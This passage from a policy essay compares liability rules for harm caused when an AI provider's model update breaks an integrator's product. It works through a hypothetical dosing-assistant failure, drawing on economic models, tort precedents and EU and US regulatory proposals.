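The modifier rule also weakens the provider's reason to be careful. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a similar problem as a game in which a provider decides how safe to make a model, an integrator decides how much safety to add, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can require a minimum level of safety from one or both.

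The table applies their simplest formulas to invented numbers. Each company's earnings equal the safety of the finished product minus the square of the safety that company added.

| Minimum safety required | Safety the provider adds | Safety of the finished product | Provider earns | Integrator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 from the integrator only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
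| 0.6 from the provider and 1.2 from the integrator | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With no minimum, each company adds 0.5 to the product's safety, because adding more would cost it more than it would bring in. If only the integrator must add at least 0.8, the provider can add nothing and rely on the integrator. The provider then loses 0.20 in revenue but saves 0.25 in costs, and the product is less safe than it would be without a rule. With suitable minimums for both, the product is safer and both companies earn more.

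A stricter minimum for the integrator alone could also produce a safe product. But if that minimum were 1.2, the provider would still add only about 0.1 and the integrator would earn nothing. Laufer and colleagues model safety standards, not compensation, and they let the companies bargain over the revenue, which this example splits equally. But a rule that always makes the integrator pay compensation offers the provider a similar saving.

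Supporters of the modifier rule could reply that integrators will choose careful providers and demand promises from them. That is realistic for large integrators, but small ones usually have to accept standard terms.

The rule also needs a definition of "substantial", and a company just below the line avoids responsibility entirely. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the EU AI Act, points out that the Commission's guidelines do not specify who is responsible for a fine-tuned model when the changes are too small to create a new one. Orrick reads this as implying that the original provider remains responsible, even though it did not make the changes and may not know about them.

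### Should the company that made the latest change pay?

The latest-change rule relies on dates, which are easier to prove than carelessness. If a product worked on Monday and failed on Tuesday after an update, it is immediately clear who is responsible under the rule. The rule also protects integrators from responsibility for changes they cannot control. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that an update to a base model can bring new errors into a product without the knowledge of the company using the model, which may be unable to reverse the update.

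Courts once used similar reasoning. In an 1842 English case, a man left his donkey on a road with its legs tied, and a wagon hit and killed it. The owner had been careless, but the driver had to pay because he had the last opportunity to avoid the accident. This reasoning softened the rule that a careless claimant recovered nothing. Courts needed it less once they began dividing losses by fault, as California's highest court did in 1975.

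Later courts have also made the earlier wrongdoer pay a share. In a 1961 Australian case, a careless driver caused an accident, and a second careless driver hit and killed a doctor who had stopped to help. The first driver had to pay a quarter of the damages.

If the company that made the latest change is held responsible, the result can depend on an accident of timing. An integrator that corrects a spelling mistake in its instructions the day after the provider's update has made the latest change. A court could avoid this problem by counting only changes that contributed to the failure. But the company that made the last contributing change was not necessarily careless, and if the failure came from an interaction between changes, the earlier change was also necessary for it.

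The rule could also discourage repairs. A provider that fixed a dangerous security flaw would have to pay for every badly written wrapper that the fix broke. An integrator with downloaded weights would have a reason to keep a flawed old version, since the integrator would become responsible by installing the corrected one. An exception for urgent fixes would help, but the parties would then argue about which fixes were urgent.

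### Should the provider pay for changes it invited?

The best argument for the invitation rule is that providers of general-purpose models earn money by letting other companies adapt them. The Future of Life Institute's draft bill takes this approach by leaving the provider responsible for routine fine-tuning and other expected changes. According to the draft, the largest developers have almost exclusive access to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is safe, and their contracts shift liability to customers who can do little to test it.

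*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains why lawmakers hesitate to go this far. A company that builds software for one task knows how customers will use it and often works with them. But a developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses, and even when it can predict the general area, it may be unable to predict a specific result.

A court could reply that a provider need only foresee the type of change. The provider of the dosing model could not have known about one wrapper's search pattern, but it knew that customers write software to read its replies.

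#### What happens to checking?

A more serious problem is that integrators and users may become less careful if somebody else pays. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) examines this in an economic model. An expert, such as a doctor, decides whether to pay to check an AI system's recommendation and whether to follow it. The developer can spend money to make the system more reliable, but its customers cannot see how much it has spent.

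If the expert is liable for injuries, the expert checks whenever it is worthwhile, but the developer spends nothing on improvement because customers will not pay more for reliability they cannot observe. If the developer is liable, it invests in improvement, but the expert may stop checking.

One of the paper's numerical examples shows the effect on checking. A risky treatment is worth 4 to the expert. It has a 30% chance of causing harm of 20 to the patient, in which case the expert also loses 4 in reputation. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80% of unreliable recommendations, which are no better than a coin toss.

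Applying the paper's formulas to these figures gives the following results when the AI recommends the treatment.

| How often the AI's information is reliable | Expert is liable | Developer is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Less than about 14% of the time | Ignores the recommendation | Follows it without checking |
| About 14% to 89% | Checks it first | Follows it without checking |
| More than about 89% | Follows it without checking | Follows it without checking |

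A stronger concern for reputation would make the expert more careful even when the developer is liable, and in some cases too cautious.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule can change as the technology improves. Making the expert liable is better only if it leads to useful checking. Once the system is reliable enough that checking is no longer worthwhile, making the developer liable is better because it gives the developer a reason to improve the system further. If customers could observe the system's reliability, making the expert liable would give both the expert and the developer the right incentives.

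The paper suggests why updates to a product already in use are dangerous, though it does not model them. The dosing assistant may have been so reliable for months that the carers stopped checking it. An update can then make it unreliable overnight, and neither the carers nor the integrator will notice if they have stopped checking. Publishing the model's average scores would not solve this, because the model becomes less reliable only when it works with this wrapper.

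De Chiara and colleagues also consider a version in which the developer pays only if the expert checked the recommendation. For the dosing assistant, the provider would be liable for an invited modification only if the integrator had tested the new version. This rule can lead to unnecessary checking, and it works only if a court can verify that the check happened. A software company could prove this with dated test results, which are probably easier to produce than evidence that a doctor thought carefully about a recommendation.

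#### What might providers do in response?

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that safety rules requiring providers to reduce the risks of modification could encourage them to ban changes outright or monitor customers extensively. Making providers liable for changes they invite could have a similar effect.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) raises the separate concern that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A provider might avoid testing how its new version writes decimals if a bad result could become evidence against it. A court can reduce this incentive by considering what the provider should have known as well as what it knew.

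### Should both companies answer to the patient?

Shared liability gives each company a financial reason to take the precautions it can take most cheaply. It also protects the patient if one company is bankrupt or hard to sue. The EU's Product Liability Directive already makes companies jointly liable, though the patient must show that each is liable in its own right. In the United States, MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some states have proposed joint liability for developers and deployers. Other states offer companies legal protection if they follow recognised risk management practices.

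Hacker and Holweg's plan for shared, or "federated", compliance would help a court divide the loss. The provider would test the base model under general conditions and publish the results and known risks. The integrator would test the adapted model in the setting where people will use it. Each party's duties would match its control over the system. The two sets of results would help show where a fault arose.

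Their plan generally protects a provider if the harm arises only after modification, but they assume that the provider no longer controls the modified model and has properly instructed its customers. A provider that can replace a hosted model still controls it, and one that replaces it without notice may not have properly instructed its customers. Their reasoning could therefore support holding a provider partly responsible for a silent update.

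The main drawback of shared liability is that a party with little of the fault can owe all of the damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a mock-juror study, illustrates the rule with an AI deployer that is 20% at fault and a user who is 80% at fault. If the user has no money, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from the deployer. As the study describes the rule, even a company that is 1% at fault may owe the full amount, though a company with no fault owes nothing.

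When a company cannot pay, the rule places the loss on another company that contributed to the injury instead of on the patient. A compensation fund could soften the effect on that other company. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* points to the US vaccine injury fund, where about 60% of awards come from settlements, without an official finding that a vaccine was to blame. If providers and integrators both paid into a similar fund, it could cover a bankrupt company's share. The fund would need to charge careless companies more to avoid weakening companies' incentive to test.

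Dividing the loss is also difficult. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who controls each layer of an AI system, from the computers to the records of its conduct. The company that controlled the failed layer would be liable. This would work if a provider's computers broke down, but it would not resolve the dosing case, because the model gave the correct amount and the wrapper did what its code specified. The fault lay in how the two layers fitted together.

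### The four rules applied to the dosing assistant

Four versions of the dosing story show how much the rules differ. In each, the new model sometimes writes ".5 mg", the wrapper misreads it, and the patient's loss is €100,000.

- In the silent update, the provider puts a new version behind an existing model name overnight and tells nobody.
- In the ignored notice, the provider gives 90 days' warning, describes the new number format and keeps both versions running. The integrator does nothing, and the provider switches on the announced date.
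- In the forced move, the integrator has fine-tuned the old model to write "0.5 mg". The provider retires that model, so the integrator repeats the training on the new base. It tests a small sample and misses the error.
- In the chosen upgrade, the integrator runs downloaded weights and installs the new version without testing it.

The table assumes that the integrator's work counts as a substantial modification. For shared liability, it uses the failure rates from the earlier four-way test. Each company bears the failures that its own change would have caused alone, and the court divides the rest according to how careful each company was. In the invented split used here, the provider bears 80% of the rest for the silent update, and the integrator bears 90% for the ignored notice and all of it for the chosen upgrade. The two companies share it equally for the forced move.

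| Version of events | Modifier rule | Latest-change rule | Invitation rule | Shared liability, after the companies settle | Cheapest cost avoider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent update | Integrator | Provider | Provider | Provider €75,000, integrator €25,000 | Provider, by giving notice |
| Ignored notice | Integrator | Provider | Provider | Integrator €87,500, provider €12,500 | Integrator, by testing |
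| Forced move | Integrator | Integrator | Provider | Integrator €52,000, provider €48,000 | Unclear, since both could have helped |
| Chosen upgrade | Integrator | Integrator | Provider | Integrator €96,000, provider €4,000 | Integrator, by testing |

The modifier rule and the invitation rule each assign responsibility the same way however carefully the companies behaved. Under the invitation rule, a provider that gives 90 days' notice is treated no better than one that gives none, and under the modifier rule, an integrator is treated no better if nobody warned it.

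The latest-change rule does better with the silent update and the chosen upgrade, but it fails when the integrator ignores a clear warning. It is also too simple for the forced move, where the integrator made the latest change only because the provider had retired the old model. The integrator knew its own training data and could have tested more prescriptions, while the provider could have kept the old model running longer.

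Shared liability is the only rule that puts most of the loss on the cheapest cost avoider in all three versions that have a clear one. That result depends partly on the invented percentages, which assume that the court judged each company's care correctly. A court that judged wrongly could divide the loss worse than a simpler rule would, and the companies would spend more on lawyers and experts. The patient's position is more certain, because shared liability lets them collect from whichever company can pay.

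The rule is harshest on the provider when the integrator chose the upgrade. The provider's final share is only €4,000, but it could owe the full €100,000 if the integrator is bankrupt. A court can avoid this by first asking whether the provider's model was defective. If ".5 mg" is an acceptable reply from a general-purpose model that the integrator chose to install, the provider should owe nothing.

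### Adding duties before anyone is hurt

Liability applies only after the first patient has been harmed. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law as the main basis for lawsuits over AI but concludes that liability alone is not enough. Governments or independent experts should also check that developers are investigating and reducing risks.

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to address the risks of modified models. A government could regulate the companies that modify them, require the original developers to guard against dangerous modifications, or rely on guidance and existing liability law without new regulation. Regulating every modifier would be hard, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. But regulating only the original developers could leave regulators unable to act against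 a customer that made a model dangerous.

They recommend voluntary guidance for both groups and binding duties for the original developers. Regulators should then watch for harm from modified models before deciding whether to regulate modifiers directly. If regulators do, the duties should cover companies that knowingly weaken a regulated model's safeguards or have other reasons to think they have created an unacceptable risk. Those companies would have to register and show that the risk was under control.

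These duties would probably not apply to the dosing assistant, because its wrapper neither weakened a safeguard nor made the model more capable. Some of the proposed guidance would still help its integrator, because original developers would identify their versions clearly and recommend ways to test modified models.

Hacker and Holweg would apply lighter duties more widely. A company that substantially modified a model would have to assess the risks before release, with an assessment proportionate to the change. One that made a minor change would review the possible consequences internally and document them. Their proposal would be more useful for the dosing assistant if a new base model also required another review, since the integrator's original review would cover only the old one.

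The Future of Life Institute's draft connects such duties to liability. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether its developer had retested it after fine-tuning, a major improvement or a change in how it was deployed. The developer would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If it could not produce them, the court could assume they were unfavourable. These records would help a court judge how careful the provider had been, although the draft does not require integrators to keep similar ones.

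The draft would also void contract terms that require another company to indemnify the developer for liability under the act. Without that ban, the provider in the silent update could be 75% responsible under shared liability and still use its standard terms to make the integrator cover the full €75,000.
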